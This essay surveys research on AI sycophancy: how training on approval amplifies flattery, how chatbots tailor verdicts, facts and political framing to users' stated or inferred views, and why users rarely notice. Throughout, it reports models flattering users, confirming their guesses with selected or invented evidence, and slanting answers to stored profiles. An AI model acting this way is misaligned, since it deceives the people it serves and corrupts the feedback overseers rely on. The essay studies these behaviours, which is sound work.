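# Why people cannot see AI flattery that matches their own beliefs and tastes

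## What it means for flattery to match the person who hears it

In research on artificial intelligence, sycophancy is an assistant's tendency to agree with, praise or side with the user more than the facts or merits support. These assistants are chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They run on large language models, which are programs that learn to produce text by training on huge amounts of it. People use chatbots to look things up, get feedback on their work and get advice about their lives. The flattery can change with the person who asks, especially when they ask for advice.

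A 15-year-old asks a chatbot whether it was wrong to get angry at their mother for going out to a sports bar without making dinner first. The chatbot answers that the teenager is not at fault. The mother then describes the same evening as a much-needed night with coworkers, and the chatbot tells her that she is not at fault either. This example comes from *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (Klem and Peters, 2026), which tested the public chat apps of four assistants on 1,000 pairs of accounts. Each pair consisted of a post from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask strangers for a verdict, and a retelling from the other party's side. Gemini 3 Flash told both parties they were not at fault in 21% of pairs, the lowest share of the four, and ChatGPT-5.3 did so in about 45%, the highest.

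Some of the cases in which the assistant told both parties they were not in the wrong may be mistakes rather than flattery, since each party gives a slanted account and the assistant had only two labels to choose from. Still, the forum's readers had sided with one party in every pair. Neither the teenager nor the mother has reason to complain, because each saw only one answer, and it was the one they wanted.

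### How approval becomes training

Developers train assistants on human approval through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which has three steps. First, they show people two answers to the same request and ask which is better. Next, they use many of these comparisons to train a second program, the reward model, which scores any answer by predicting how much people will like it. Finally, they use reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, to make the assistant more likely to give high-scoring answers.

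A slight bias among the raters can grow large during training. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) worked out the mathematics in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. In the usual reward model, if one answer scores higher than another by $d$, a rater prefers it with probability $1/(1+e^{-d})$. Idealised training then multiplies each answer's starting probability by $e^{\beta r}$, where $r$ is the answer's score and $\beta$ measures how strongly training favours high scores, and rescales the results so that they add up to one.

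Suppose raters pick the answer that agrees with a mistaken user 60% of the time, and the starting model agrees with such users 30% of the time. If all agreeing answers get one score and all correcting answers get another, training at $\beta = 1$ raises agreement to 39%, and training at $\beta = 5$ raises it to 76%. More generally, agreement rises exactly when the agreeing answers have a larger average weight $e^{\beta r}$ than the correcting ones. If the starting model never agrees with the mistake, training leaves agreement at zero.

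The raters in this example show a preference bias, a systematic gap between what people approve of and what is true or good for them. Training a model on their approval passes the bias on to the model. Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, surveyed 106 researchers, and 89% agreed that training on human preferences is the primary cause of sycophancy.

The measurements support that view less than one would expect. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta, 2026) examined three collections of human comparisons between answers. The preferred answer was more agreeable than its rival more often than it was less agreeable, but only by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, and much of the gap came from cases where the user deserved agreement. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three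 small open models at every stage of their training. Before preference training, when the models had learned only from raw text and example conversations, they already showed at least 92% of the sycophancy they showed after it.

Approval is one way flattery gets into a model, but probably not the only one. Yang and colleagues' models are far smaller than the leading commercial assistants, and as the arithmetic above shows, a gap of a few points grows large under heavy optimisation. But people also choose the example conversations, so human taste can enter before anyone compares two answers. Fixing the ratings alone might leave a lot of flattery in place.

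### Liking a wrong answer and failing to check one

Some bad ratings come from preference bias, and others come from a rater's inability to spot an error. Suppose one rater reads two replies about whether a tax cut paid for itself. He could look up the budget figures and knows how to read them, but he picks the wrong reply because it vindicates the party he votes for. Another rater compares two proofs in a branch of mathematics she never studied. She cannot find the error in the fourth line of one proof, and picks that proof because it reads more smoothly.

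Her mistake is a verification failure, which comes from being unable to check an answer rather than from liking it. Both raters' mistakes appear in the training data as a vote for the wrong answer, but the remedies have little in common. She needs more time, a proof checker or a mathematician's help. An economist would help him only if the economist did not share his attachment to the party.

The distinction is less clear for personal advice. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee et al., 2025) points out that questions about one's own life have no standard answer, which makes it hard for users or developers to judge a single reply. A rater with nothing to check a reply against will often judge it by what she likes, and then she makes both errors at once.

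### Praise, agreement and silent fitting

In ordinary English, a sycophant flatters the powerful for personal gain. AI researchers mostly leave out the motive, as Ye and colleagues found in a review of 70 papers, and use the word for a pattern in a model's answers. The pattern takes at least three forms, which differ in how easily a user could spot them.

Open praise is the most obvious kind of flattery, as when a chatbot calls the user fantastic or calls a middling essay brilliant. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) found that excessive praise is mostly for what users produce rather than for the users themselves.

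Agreement with a user's stated view is the form of flattery that researchers have studied most. For example, a user writes that the answer to a sum is 5, and the model gives 5 too, though it would otherwise have given the correct answer, 6. Experiments in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) showed that language models represent this behaviour and open praise separately, so researchers can reduce one without changing the other. A model that no longer praises users openly may therefore agree with them as readily as before.

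A model can fit its answer to a user's views even when the user hasn't stated them, by inferring from earlier conversations or a stored profile what the user probably thinks. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) calls this perspective sycophancy. It gives the example of a model that describes a news article from a liberal or conservative perspective to suit the reader, without endorsing either side. The reader sees a summary and has no particular sentence to object to.

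In Ye and colleagues' study, experts rated selecting information to support the user's opinion about as sycophantic as unwarranted praise. On a scale from −3 (highly non-sycophantic) to +3 (highly sycophantic), the averages were 1.75 and 1.74. Yet of the 70 papers, 44 dealt with open agreement on checkable questions, and only 16 with the subtle slanting of answers on matters of opinion.

### Three kinds of flattery, by who stands outside

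Whether anyone is in a position to object depends on something else: who receives the flattering answer and who does not.

Tailored flattery changes with the user, so people with opposing views are each told they are right. The mother and her child both received this kind of flattery, and each would object to the other's answer but never sees it. According to *Alignment Without Understanding* (2025), personalization turns generic flattery into something meaningful to the individual, which presumably also makes it more welcome.

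Group slant is a fixed leaning in a model's answers that one group of observers shares and another does not. For example, an assistant might put family harmony above personal independence in every quarrel, no matter who asks. Users raised to think that way would find its advice sensible, and others would find it preachy. Something like this may already exist. Klem and Peters cite studies in which American and Chinese models reflected the values of their home cultures, though they also cite one in which the Chinese model DeepSeek was closer to American survey answers than to Chinese ones. A group slant is flattery only in a loose sense, because the model does not adjust its answers to the user. It pleases people who already agree with it, and if those people also rate the answers, training will reinforce it.

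Universal flattery is flattery that nearly everyone likes. A first-time novelist will be glad to hear that the manuscript is ready for a publisher, whatever their politics, religion or country. A conservative can often notice a liberal slant, but no comparable group of users is likely to notice this flattery, because nearly everyone who writes a book wants it to be good.

### Where adaptation ends and flattery begins

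A good assistant should treat people differently. It should answer a French speaker in French, explain a diagnosis more simply to a child than to a nurse, and suggest meatless recipes to someone who has asked for them. The experts in Ye and colleagues' study rated such adjustments on the harmless side of the scale. Copying a user's communication style averaged −0.27, and giving simpler answers to users who seem less educated averaged −0.56.

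*When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (Li, Barry and colleagues, 2026) classes an answer as sycophantic when three conditions all hold. The user gives a cue, such as a belief, a preference or a self-image. The answer moves toward that cue. The move also makes the answer less honest or careful: it loses accuracy, skips a needed correction, hides uncertainty or leaves out relevant alternatives. Answering in French to suit the user is therefore not sycophantic, and neither is warmth that leaves the substance unchanged.

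The rule is harder to apply when the user is right, because agreement is then correct but may still be deference. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, argue that a change of answer should be judged by the support available at the time, not by whether the new answer turns out to be true. By that standard, a model has learned something if it changes its answer because of a good argument, but it has deferred if the user only said "I don't think so", even if the user was correct.

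Experts are unsure how to judge a switch from a wrong answer to a right one after pushback, and rated it almost exactly neutral. Too much resistance to suggestions is also a problem. In Shapira, Cheng and Orgad's tests, Claude Opus 5 adopted an answer that the user suggested 21% of the time, against 78% for Claude Sonnet 5. When a source described as trustworthy made the suggestion, the figures were 27% and 98%. Half of the suggestions were correct, so some of Opus 5's apparent resistance to flattery was a failure to accept correct answers.

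Matters of taste have no correct answer. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' grading scheme gives separate labels to claims that rest on values or faith and to claims about personal experience, so graders don't have to mark them true or false. If a user says she prefers free verse to sonnets, the assistant can accept that as a fact about her. It is flattering her if it tells her that free verse is the higher art and tells a user who prefers sonnets the opposite. Neither answer can be proved false, so people can detect the flattery only by comparing the two.

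Someone who has just lost a parent and wants kind words does not need a list of caveats, and under Li and colleagues' rule, acknowledging grief is empathy. But comfort can also include a judgment. Cheng, Lee and colleagues describe a user who writes that she thinks she did something wrong, and an assistant that replies that she did what was right for her. The reply contradicts her stated view but still flatters her, because it matches what she hoped to hear. OpenAI's guidelines of October 2025, which Ye and colleagues quote, distinguish affirming a person's feelings from affirming an ungrounded belief. That distinction seems right as far as it goes, and it matters most when the person will act on the belief, for instance by not apologising.

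People can apply distinctions like these with some consistency. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' automated grader agreed with the majority of three human judges on 275 of 299 examples, although the judges had discussed their disagreements before choosing final labels. Ye and colleagues' experts rated alone and often disagreed with one another, but their average ratings were stable. One person's opinion that an answer is flattering is therefore weak evidence, even if that person studies flattery professionally.

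### Why it matters whether people can see it

Training a model on people's approval depends on their judgments being good enough to learn from, or at least on people noticing when they aren't. If users and raters can see a preference bias, they can mark flattering answers down, complain about them or ask for something better, and the next round of training will improve the model. If they can't see it, their approval is unsafe to train on, because collecting more of it would make the model better at flattery they don't notice.

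There are good reasons to think that people can see flattery that matches their own beliefs and tastes. Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) note in *Social Sycophancy* that OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model after the public objected to its flattery. Ordinary raters also sometimes prefer less agreeable answers. One of the three collections that Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined came from a project that set out to capture diverse values, with annotators in five countries. When users made unsupported claims about themselves, those annotators chose the less agreeable answer more often, by 7.7 points. On this view, the bias is real but can be corrected by choosing raters and instructions more carefully.

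The opposing view rests on how people judge flattery when they receive it. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, Cheng, Lee and colleagues had people read answers from, or chat with, either a sycophantic or a more critical assistant about a personal conflict. Participants rated the sycophantic answers about 9% higher in quality, trusted that assistant more and were more willing to use it again. They judged the answers to be better rather than experiencing them as flattery they enjoyed. Public outcry over GPT-4o does little to weaken this argument, since gushing praise is the easiest kind to notice. Flattery that fits one person's convictions is much harder for that person to notice, and the people who would object to it don't see it because they are reading their own answers.

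## The argument that a shared bias is invisible

A short argument explains why people might never notice flattery that fits their own convictions:

1. An assistant's answers depend on the views of the person who asks.
2. Each person sees only the answers that the assistant gives to them.
3. People judge those answers by the same views that shaped them.
4. Therefore, nothing in a person's own experience marks the answers as biased.

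Suppose a tenant who supports rent control asks an assistant whether the policy works. The assistant describes studies in which tenants kept their homes longer. A landlord who opposes rent control asks the same question and reads about studies in which owners took flats off the market. The tenant never sees the landlord's answer. Her answer seems balanced to her because it gives most weight to what she thinks matters most, and his may seem balanced to him for the same reason.

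The first premise is about how AI systems behave and is tested in the next section. The second describes how people ordinarily use chatbots, although they could compare their screens with each other's. Most of the dispute is about the third, because people also judge answers by what they know, by what happens when they follow the advice, and by how much they trust their own impartiality.

### Earlier versions of the argument

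Parts of this argument appear in writing on AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend. Ajeya Cotra (2021), in *Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning*, compares people who train AI to an eight-year-old who inherits a trillion-dollar company and must hire an adult to run it. Some applicants are sycophants, who will do whatever keeps the child happy in the short term. The child can't tell a good business plan from one that only sounds good. This is mostly a verification failure, because the child lacks knowledge rather than having a bias that the applicants play to.

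Cotra's longer 2022 essay, *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*, comes closer to making this argument. It imagines a company that trains a powerful model on human approval, and argues that the evaluators' political biases could push the model to lie about some topics. If the Catholic Church had trained such a model in the 1400s, the model would probably have earned more reward by hiding or softening the fact that the Earth goes round the Sun. Cotra would be very surprised if today's engineers did not also mistake some truths for dangerous or immoral lies.

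The Church example relies on premise 3 but not on premise 2. Even if all the evaluators read the same answers and compared notes, they would still approve of the wrong one. Their bias is a group slant, whereas the tenant and the landlord each receive tailored flattery. Cotra is more concerned with what such rewards teach a model than with what evaluators can perceive, and she doesn't think that telling evaluators what they want to hear would by itself threaten humanity.

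Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divided the weaknesses of RLHF into tractable ones, which better practice could address, and fundamental ones, which would take a different method to overcome. They cited Cotra on models that pander to evaluators' biases, and classed biased evaluators as a tractable problem because developers can select and train evaluators more carefully. They classed models' ability to mislead people into approving of bad answers as a fundamental problem.

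They call the distinction soft, and the invisibility argument blurs it further. To select unbiased raters, a developer must be able to recognise bias. Casper and colleagues note that OpenAI described choosing raters who agreed with its researchers' judgments. This can screen out biases the researchers don't have, but it tends to keep the ones they do. Testing the finished model may not reveal those biases either, because developers often rely on human approval there too, so the same mistakes can occur in both training and testing.

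### How flattery disappears into a rating

A simple model makes the argument more precise:

rating = quality + *b* × match

Quality is how good the answer is on its merits. Match is 1 if the answer fits the rater's views and 0 if it doesn't. The number *b* is how many points the rater unknowingly adds for the fit.

Say the tenant's assistant gives answers of quality 5 on a ten-point scale, and her *b* is 2. If every answer fits her views, she rates every answer 7. She would also give 7 to an assistant whose answers deserved a 7 and did nothing to please her, so she can't tell from her ratings which assistant she has. More ratings don't help, because as long as match stays at 1, each rating depends only on the sum of quality and *b*, and a 7 could be 5 + 2, 6 + 1 or 7 + 0.

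A flattering reply can also get a higher rating than a better reply. A reply of quality 6 that doesn't fit the tenant's views gets a 6, which is less than the flattering reply of quality 5 gets. In general, the flattering reply is rated higher as long as its quality is less than *b* points lower. A developer who trains on such ratings can therefore lose almost two points of quality while the average rating goes up.

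The value of 2 is only for illustration, and the real figure is probably smaller. Cheng and colleagues found that participants rated the quality of sycophantic answers 9% higher, a difference of 0.46 points on a seven-point scale in their live conversations. Even that is a rough guide to *b*, because the researchers had instructed the non-sycophantic assistant to treat the user's actions as unreasonable and morally unacceptable. Some participants may have disliked its harshness, and some of its criticism may have been unfair.

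The model also assumes that quality and match are separate. That is reasonable for a question about tax revenue, but less so for a request for a poem, where fitting the reader's taste is part of what makes the poem good.

### A missing comparison and a shared standard

Premises 2 and 3 describe different causes of blindness, though people often confuse them. If the tenant lacks a comparison, match never changes, and she never sees a 5 next to her 7s. If she shares the bias, she counts match as part of quality, so even with the 5 and the 7 side by side, she would conclude that the 5 was the worse answer.

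A missing comparison can mislead even people who have no bias. Batista and Griffiths prove in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) that a perfectly rational person will grow surer of a guess without getting closer to the truth if a chatbot, without the person knowing, keeps choosing examples that fit the guess. They tested the idea on 557 people, who had to discover the rule behind the numbers 2, 4, 6. The rule was that all three must be even. Over three rounds, participants stated a guess and a chatbot showed them another set of numbers that obeyed the rule.

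If the chatbot had instructions to confirm guesses, someone who guessed "increases by 2" might see 8, 10, 12. Only 8.4% of participants in that group found the rule. When the numbers came from a random list unrelated to the guesses, 29.5% found it. Participants who used the ordinary chatbot, which had no instructions about which numbers to choose, did no better than the group whose guesses were confirmed, and only 5.9% of them found the rule.

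Few people have any stake in whether numbers go up by two. These participants lacked evidence chosen without regard to their guess. The group given evidence chosen to contradict their guess, such as 2, 8, 14, had a success rate of 14.1%, and its lead over the confirming group could be due to chance.

A shared standard can mislead people into favouring the more flattering answer even when they can compare two side by side. Chatbot Arena is a public website where users put a question to two models, read both answers and vote for the better one. Bhattacharjee and colleagues looked at votes on moral and interpersonal claims that their grader had marked as invalid. The winning answer was the more agreeable one more often than the losing answer was, by 23.4 percentage points.

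In the collection designed to capture diverse values, the same kind of claim produced a 2.3-point gap in the opposite direction. So *b* depends on who does the rating, and perhaps on how the task is presented.

The two causes call for different remedies. Someone who lacks a comparison needs to see the answer a different user would get. If a whole group of raters shares a bias, the remedy is a judge from outside the group or a test that doesn't depend on anyone's approval.

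Either remedy can fail badly on its own. The tenant might read the answer the landlord got and decide that the assistant panders to landlords. That would fit the finding in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje et al., 2025) that people saw chatbots that agreed with them as unbiased and chatbots that disagreed with them as highly biased. An outside judge who reads only the answer the tenant got may find it one-sided, but he can't tell whether the assistant leans that way with everyone or changed its answer for her.

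### Impossible to see, or seldom seen

The argument's conclusion can be read in two ways. The strong reading is that people cannot detect the bias from their own answers, even in principle. A single clear case of detection would refute this as a general rule. The weak reading is that people seldom detect the bias in practice, and testing it requires evidence about many ordinary users.

The arithmetic supports the strong claim only if match stays at 1 and the rater has no other information about quality. Real conversations often break the first condition, because people change their minds, ask on behalf of a friend, or argue the other side for practice. If the assistant's answers change too, an attentive user has some evidence of flattery.

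Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) simulated such a user in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*. She is perfectly rational and wants to know which of two statements is true. In each of 100 rounds, she states the view she currently leans towards, and the chatbot reports a piece of evidence. In a fixed share of rounds, it reports whatever best supports the view she has just stated, even if it has to make the evidence up. In the rest, it reports a true piece of evidence chosen at random. She knows that the chatbot may flatter her, but not how often.

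On average, the user learned roughly how often the chatbot flattered her, because the evidence tended to follow her opinions. The strong claim is therefore false for her. But she detected flattery best when it was frequent. If the chatbot flattered her in 10% to 50% of rounds, she was more likely to become 99% sure of the false statement than if it never flattered her. Above that level, she grew suspicious quickly and that risk declined.

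A chatbot that could only select among true facts misled this wary user more often than one that could also invent false ones. Chandra and colleagues suspect that selection leaves fainter statistical traces. The user was simulated, and in some cases the added risk was small. But this user did not want agreement and never reasoned incorrectly, so real people probably do worse. The result supports the weak claim most clearly for flattery that is occasional and consists of true statements.

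Some users notice when their chatbots flatter them. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, studied half a year of posts and comments from a Reddit forum about ChatGPT. One user had offered the chatbot deliberately weak business ideas and found that it supported them all. Others had posed as a different person or put the same question to another company's model. One of the argument's premises did not hold for these users, because they had found a comparison or used a standard that didn't depend on what they wanted to hear. Their posts refute the strong claim for anyone willing to run such tests. They are little help in estimating how common detection is, because people who didn't notice flattery had no reason to post about it.

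Experiments with people who weren't looking for flattery bear more directly on the weak claim. When Cheng and colleagues asked participants to describe the assistant they had used, those who had talked to the sycophantic one used words like "objective" and "fair" about as often as those who had talked to the critical one. Along with Rathje and colleagues' finding, this suggests that people often mistake flattery for impartiality when nothing prompts them to look for it. Both results come from brief conversations, though, and someone who uses the same assistant for a year has more chances to notice the flattery.

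### Facts can be checked

The tenant could look up the research on rent control. If she did, she would no longer be judging the answer only by her own views, and premise 3 would fail. This objection succeeds for factual questions whose answers are easy to find, such as a tax rate or the date of a treaty.

Fact-checking is less effective when the bias lies in what the assistant leaves out. Chandra and colleagues give the example of a user who has doubts about vaccines. The day's news includes a study that found no link between vaccines and autism, and a child's severe allergic reaction to a flu shot. The chatbot mentions only the allergic reaction. If the user checks that report, she will find that it is true. To discover the bias, she would have to look for a study she has never heard of.

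People's searches can also reflect their bias. Batista and Griffiths cite research in which people often searched for "caffeine health risks" or "caffeine health benefits", depending on what they already believed, instead of the neutral "caffeine health effects". They didn't recognise this bias. Checking also doesn't help if the accepted authorities are wrong. An evaluator for the Church in the 1400s could have consulted the most learned people he knew about the Earth's motion and still marked the true answer as false.

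Checking facts settles only part of a moral question. The teenager from the previous section, whose mother went out without making dinner, could find out whether there was food in the fridge, but he could not look up whether she owed him a cooked meal. There is even less to look up on matters of taste, although a user may catch the assistant contradicting itself. Some users in Noshin and colleagues' study became suspicious when ChatGPT took a different position depending on how they put the question.

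### Bad advice has consequences

Flattery could also come to light when people act on it. Cotra describes a model that gives financial advice and wins approval by putting its customers' money into Ponzi schemes, which appear to pay very high returns until the money is gone. She expects that people will sometimes notice such failures afterwards and give the model a lower rating, but she is unsure whether this would make it honest or just better at hiding its failures.

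Consequences correct mistakes well when they come quickly and have an obvious cause. A cook whose recipe gives the wrong oven temperature finds out the same evening. Many factual errors are exposed this way, but moral and personal ones seldom are. Suppose an assistant tells a woman that she was right not to apologise to a friend, and the friendship fades. Because she can't see what an apology would have done, she could conclude either that the advice was bad or that the friend was as unreasonable as the assistant had implied.

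The assistant's answer can also influence how a user interprets the outcome. Cheng and colleagues found that the sycophantic assistant was less likely than the critical one to mention the other person in a conflict or consider that person's point of view. A user who has heard only her own side has less reason to blame the advice when things go badly.

Nobody suffers for believing that free verse is the higher art. But if a novelist's friends and chatbot have both flattered her about a weak manuscript, rejections from publishers may correct her belief that it is ready. Such corrections do little for training if raters score an answer as soon as they have read it, before anyone has acted on it.

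### People can reflect on their own bias

Most people know that they like to hear they are right, and could in theory allow for it, but they don't know how much to allow. Suppose the tenant suspects that she gives extra points to answers on her side, and guesses that her *b* is between 0 and 3. Her rating of 7 could then mean a true quality anywhere from 4 to 7. She has good reason to be less confident in the answer, but she still can't tell where in that range it falls.

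In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested whether a prompt to reflect would help. They had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a sycophantic chatbot. Some saw a banner above the chat that read, "It may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong." Others saw the same warning with an added line about harm to relationships and well-being. Both warnings lowered people's trust in the chatbot and made it seem less objective, by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations.

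People's belief that they were in the right fell by only 0.08 or 0.09 standard deviations, which could be due to chance. The researchers had decided in advance that an effect of 0.15 would be large enough to matter, and they couldn't rule out a drop of that size. So the warnings may have helped a little, but participants became more sceptical of the chatbot without clearly becoming more sceptical of the conclusion it had led them to. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest this may be because people readily accept that a bias affects others but doubt that it affects them.

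Developers could instead hire more reflective raters. The 2022 essay grants that such raters would stop a model from benefiting from their factual errors. The model would still have an incentive to exploit whatever biases they had.

Reflection helps most with factual questions, where a suspicious user can check the answer. If she asks a moral question about a quarrel, she can retell it from the other person's side and ask again, which gives her the comparison she lacked. In matters of taste there may be nothing to correct, unless the assistant starts telling her that her taste is superior.

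### The argument seems to undermine whoever makes it

If nobody can see a bias they share, it is unclear how anyone could know that such biases exist. A person who gives an example has evidently seen the bias, but without an example they seem to have no evidence for it.

Part of the reply is that people can have good reason to think they are biased without knowing where. An author may believe every sentence in her book and still expect it to contain a mistake. Cotra reasons the same way about the engineers who train AI today. She points to groups whose errors are easy to see from outside, such as the medieval Church and the plantation owners of the American South before the Civil War, and infers that these engineers have errors of their own.

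The argument is easier to answer when the flattery is tailored to each user. A researcher can ask an assistant about rent control once as a tenant and once as a landlord, and show that the two answers conflict. Her own opinion of rent control doesn't matter, because the evidence is the difference between the answers. She would have more trouble exposing a slant that she shares with all her colleagues.

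The objection does show that users' silence is not evidence of hidden flattery, because users would be just as silent if the assistant weren't flattering them. Counting every lack of complaints as confirmation makes the claim impossible to refute. The weak claim can be tested if its supporters commit to a prediction, for example that comparing answers across users will reveal differences the users had not reported. If careful comparisons kept finding none, that would count against the claim.

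The reply works well for questions of fact, since later evidence has often shown that an earlier consensus was wrong. For moral questions, the inference from history assumes that people today judge better than their ancestors did, and a sceptic may say that standards have merely changed. The objection is strongest for matters of taste, because if everyone shares a taste, it is hard to say what an unbiased answer would be.

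## Whether assistants change their answers to suit the user

The argument that people cannot see flattery that matches their own beliefs and tastes depends on the premise that an assistant's answers vary with the user's views. Researchers test this premise by keeping the question the same, changing the information the assistant has about the user, and comparing the answers. An assistant can infer a user's views from the wording of the question, a description of the user, or earlier conversations. A model that barely responds to one of these cues can respond strongly to another.

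### The wording of the question

*Ask don't tell*, a paper by Dubois, Ududec and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute, compared how models respond to questions and to statements of a view. For example, a user might ask, "Does cold weather cause colds?" She might instead write that it does, that she believes it does, or that she is convinced it does. Models were substantially more sycophantic towards statements than towards questions, and sycophancy rose with each increase in expressed certainty. Putting the view in the first person raised it further.

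*Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) summarises an experiment by Wang and colleagues in which a user's opinion could override what a model knew, regardless of how much expertise the user claimed. This result counts against the idea that models simply defer to people who sound sure.

How open a user seems to correction also affects the answer. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models 3,298 messages designed to draw unwarranted agreement. On average, the models failed to make a needed correction in 34.2% of their answers when the user seemed closed to disagreement, compared with 14.0% when the user seemed open to it. If models treat real users the same way, the people least inclined to question an answer receive the most undeserved agreement.

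Dubois and colleagues also had models turn the user's statement into a question before answering it, and this reduced sycophancy more than telling the models not to be sycophantic. Users can do the same by asking instead of asserting, but that removes the cue only from the message they are writing.

### A political label

An assistant may have information about a user's politics but not her opinion on the question at hand. In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of this kind of identity cue separately from the effect of a stated opinion. They wrote 450 political dilemmas about the economy, welfare, energy, technology and diplomacy, and paired each with a short news item containing evidence for both the left and the right. Thirteen models each wrote short opinions on the news items, whereas standard political questionnaires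 make a model choose between fixed options.

In some runs, the prompt described the user as a member of one of nine groups of American voters, such as "Committed Conservatives". In others, the user argued for the left or the right in the first person without saying who they were. The remaining runs had both cues or neither. Three language models then scored every answer from −10 (far left) to +10 (far right).

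All 13 models shifted their answers towards the position they associated with the label, though no user in those runs had expressed a view. Kimi K2.5 shifted most, with a gap of 15.8 points between its answers for right-leaning and left-leaning users. The gap was 14.4 points for GLM-4.7, but only 4.6 for Llama 3.3 70B and 4.0 for Mistral Small 3.2.

This order almost reversed when users stated their opinions. Llama's answers to users who argued for the right and for the left were 10.3 points apart, and Mistral's were 8.3 points apart. Qwen3-32B's answers hardly changed, and Kimi's leaned away from whatever the user had argued. Across the 13 models, the rank correlation between the two kinds of susceptibility was −0.76, where −1 would be a perfect reversal. Thirteen models are too few to establish the exact order, but Kimi would clearly have ranked among the most independent models in a test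 that used only stated opinions.

When a user supplied both cues, the combined shift was smaller than the sum of the separate shifts. Depending on the model, the average combined shift in either direction was between 3.8 and 7.1 points, while the separate shifts summed to between 6.6 and 10.5. The combined shift was usually close to the larger of the two separate shifts. A label therefore makes the most difference when users have not stated their opinions.

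Sometimes the models followed the user's political label rather than the opinion the user expressed. When a user described as a Committed Conservative argued for the left-leaning side, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120B still moved almost 7 points to the right. A conservative who favours strict pollution rules could therefore get the answer a typical conservative would like. She would be more likely than most people to notice the tailoring, because the answer wouldn't match her own view.

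When the label does fit, there is less to notice. The judges marked 9% of answers as leaving out one side's facts when there was no cue, 20% when there was a label and 28% when there was a stated opinion. They marked 18%, 30% and 38% as treating one position as the only defensible one. Fu and colleagues conclude that tailoring to identity is harder to detect because the answer leans towards the user but more often looks balanced.

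These figures show how much models can change their answers, which may be more than they do in ordinary use. The descriptions included the group's politics, so the models had little to guess. The instructions also told them that they were writing for a user with that background and must not mention it, which encourages tailoring and hides it. The scores are also imprecise, since the judges' average scores correlated only 0.63 with human ratings on 100 answers to users who had supplied both cues.

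Fu and colleagues assigned five of the models a left-wing, centrist or right-wing character. This changed the models' initial answers but had almost no effect on how far a user could move those answers.

Different cues may work through different parts of a model, which would help explain why a model can change its answer in response to one cue but not another. In *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied three small models on science questions that the models answered correctly until a user stated a wrong opinion. Language models process text in layers, and components called attention heads carry information from one part of the text to another. In Llama 3.1 8B, a few early heads passed on the user's opinion several layers before the model settled on an answer. Switching those heads off removed most of the sycophancy and barely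 affected accuracy on questions without an opinion. When the user only asked "Are you sure?", a different set of heads suppressed the original answer. Chen and colleagues did not test identity labels, which might work in yet another way.

### What the assistant remembers

Most chatbots can now store details about their users and use them in later conversations. Suppose the tenant from the previous section asks her assistant in March for help with a letter objecting to a rent increase. The assistant stores a note that she rents her flat and that money is tight. In June, she asks whether rent control works. She wants a neutral answer, so she words the question neutrally, but the assistant receives the note along with it. She can't remove that cue by rewording her question, and she may not remember that it exists.

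Jain and colleagues studied this with real conversations. For two weeks, 38 American college students used a chatbot for whatever they would normally ask one, sending an average of 90 messages each. The researchers then asked five models for advice on ten personal conflicts, adapted from Reddit posts in which readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong. They counted an answer as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the user had done anything wrong.

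The models answered with no context, with a student's chat history, or with a memory profile, a summary of the student drawn from that history. The table shows how often they gave sycophantic answers without context and how many percentage points each kind of context added.

| Model | No context | Chat history | Memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
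| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | no significant change |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | no significant change | no significant change |

Much of this increase may come from a greater readiness to side with anyone, which is closer to universal flattery than to tailoring. The memory profiles came with an instruction to personalise the answer, and Jain and colleagues suspect that such instructions matter more than the profile's contents. Long conversations that had nothing to do with the student also made three of the models more agreeable, by 5 to 15 points. Where the researchers measured how well a model understood a student's personality, better understanding did not lead to significantly more agreement.

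Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested whether the content of a profile matters. They placed a one-paragraph description of an invented user directly before a message written for that user. This raised inappropriate agreement by 7.0 percentage points on average, whereas a description of somebody else made little difference. The rate rose in all 14 models, by between 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. When a long conversation about maths, science and coding came between the profile and the message, the average effect fell to 3.9 points.

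The tenant's question about rent control most resembles Jain and colleagues' other experiment, in which the models explained government policies on topics such as immigration and taxes. The questions expressed no opinion. Each student read pairs of explanations, one written with access to their chat history and one without, and rated on a four-point scale how closely each explanation matched their political views.

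Access to the history made no significant difference on average, but it did matter whether the model could work out the student's politics from it. Explanations were a quarter to half a point closer to the student's views when the model described those views very accurately than when it declined to guess. The students rated GPT-4.1 Mini's description of their politics as reasonably accurate in 71% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4's in 45%, even though they had talked to the models largely about coursework, writing and daily life.

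This is the most direct evidence that an assistant can fit its answers to views a user has never stated, but it is limited because it comes from only 38 people and two models that are now old. The same students rated both the model's picture of them and its explanations, so part of the link may come from some students rating everything generously.

### How training produces tailoring

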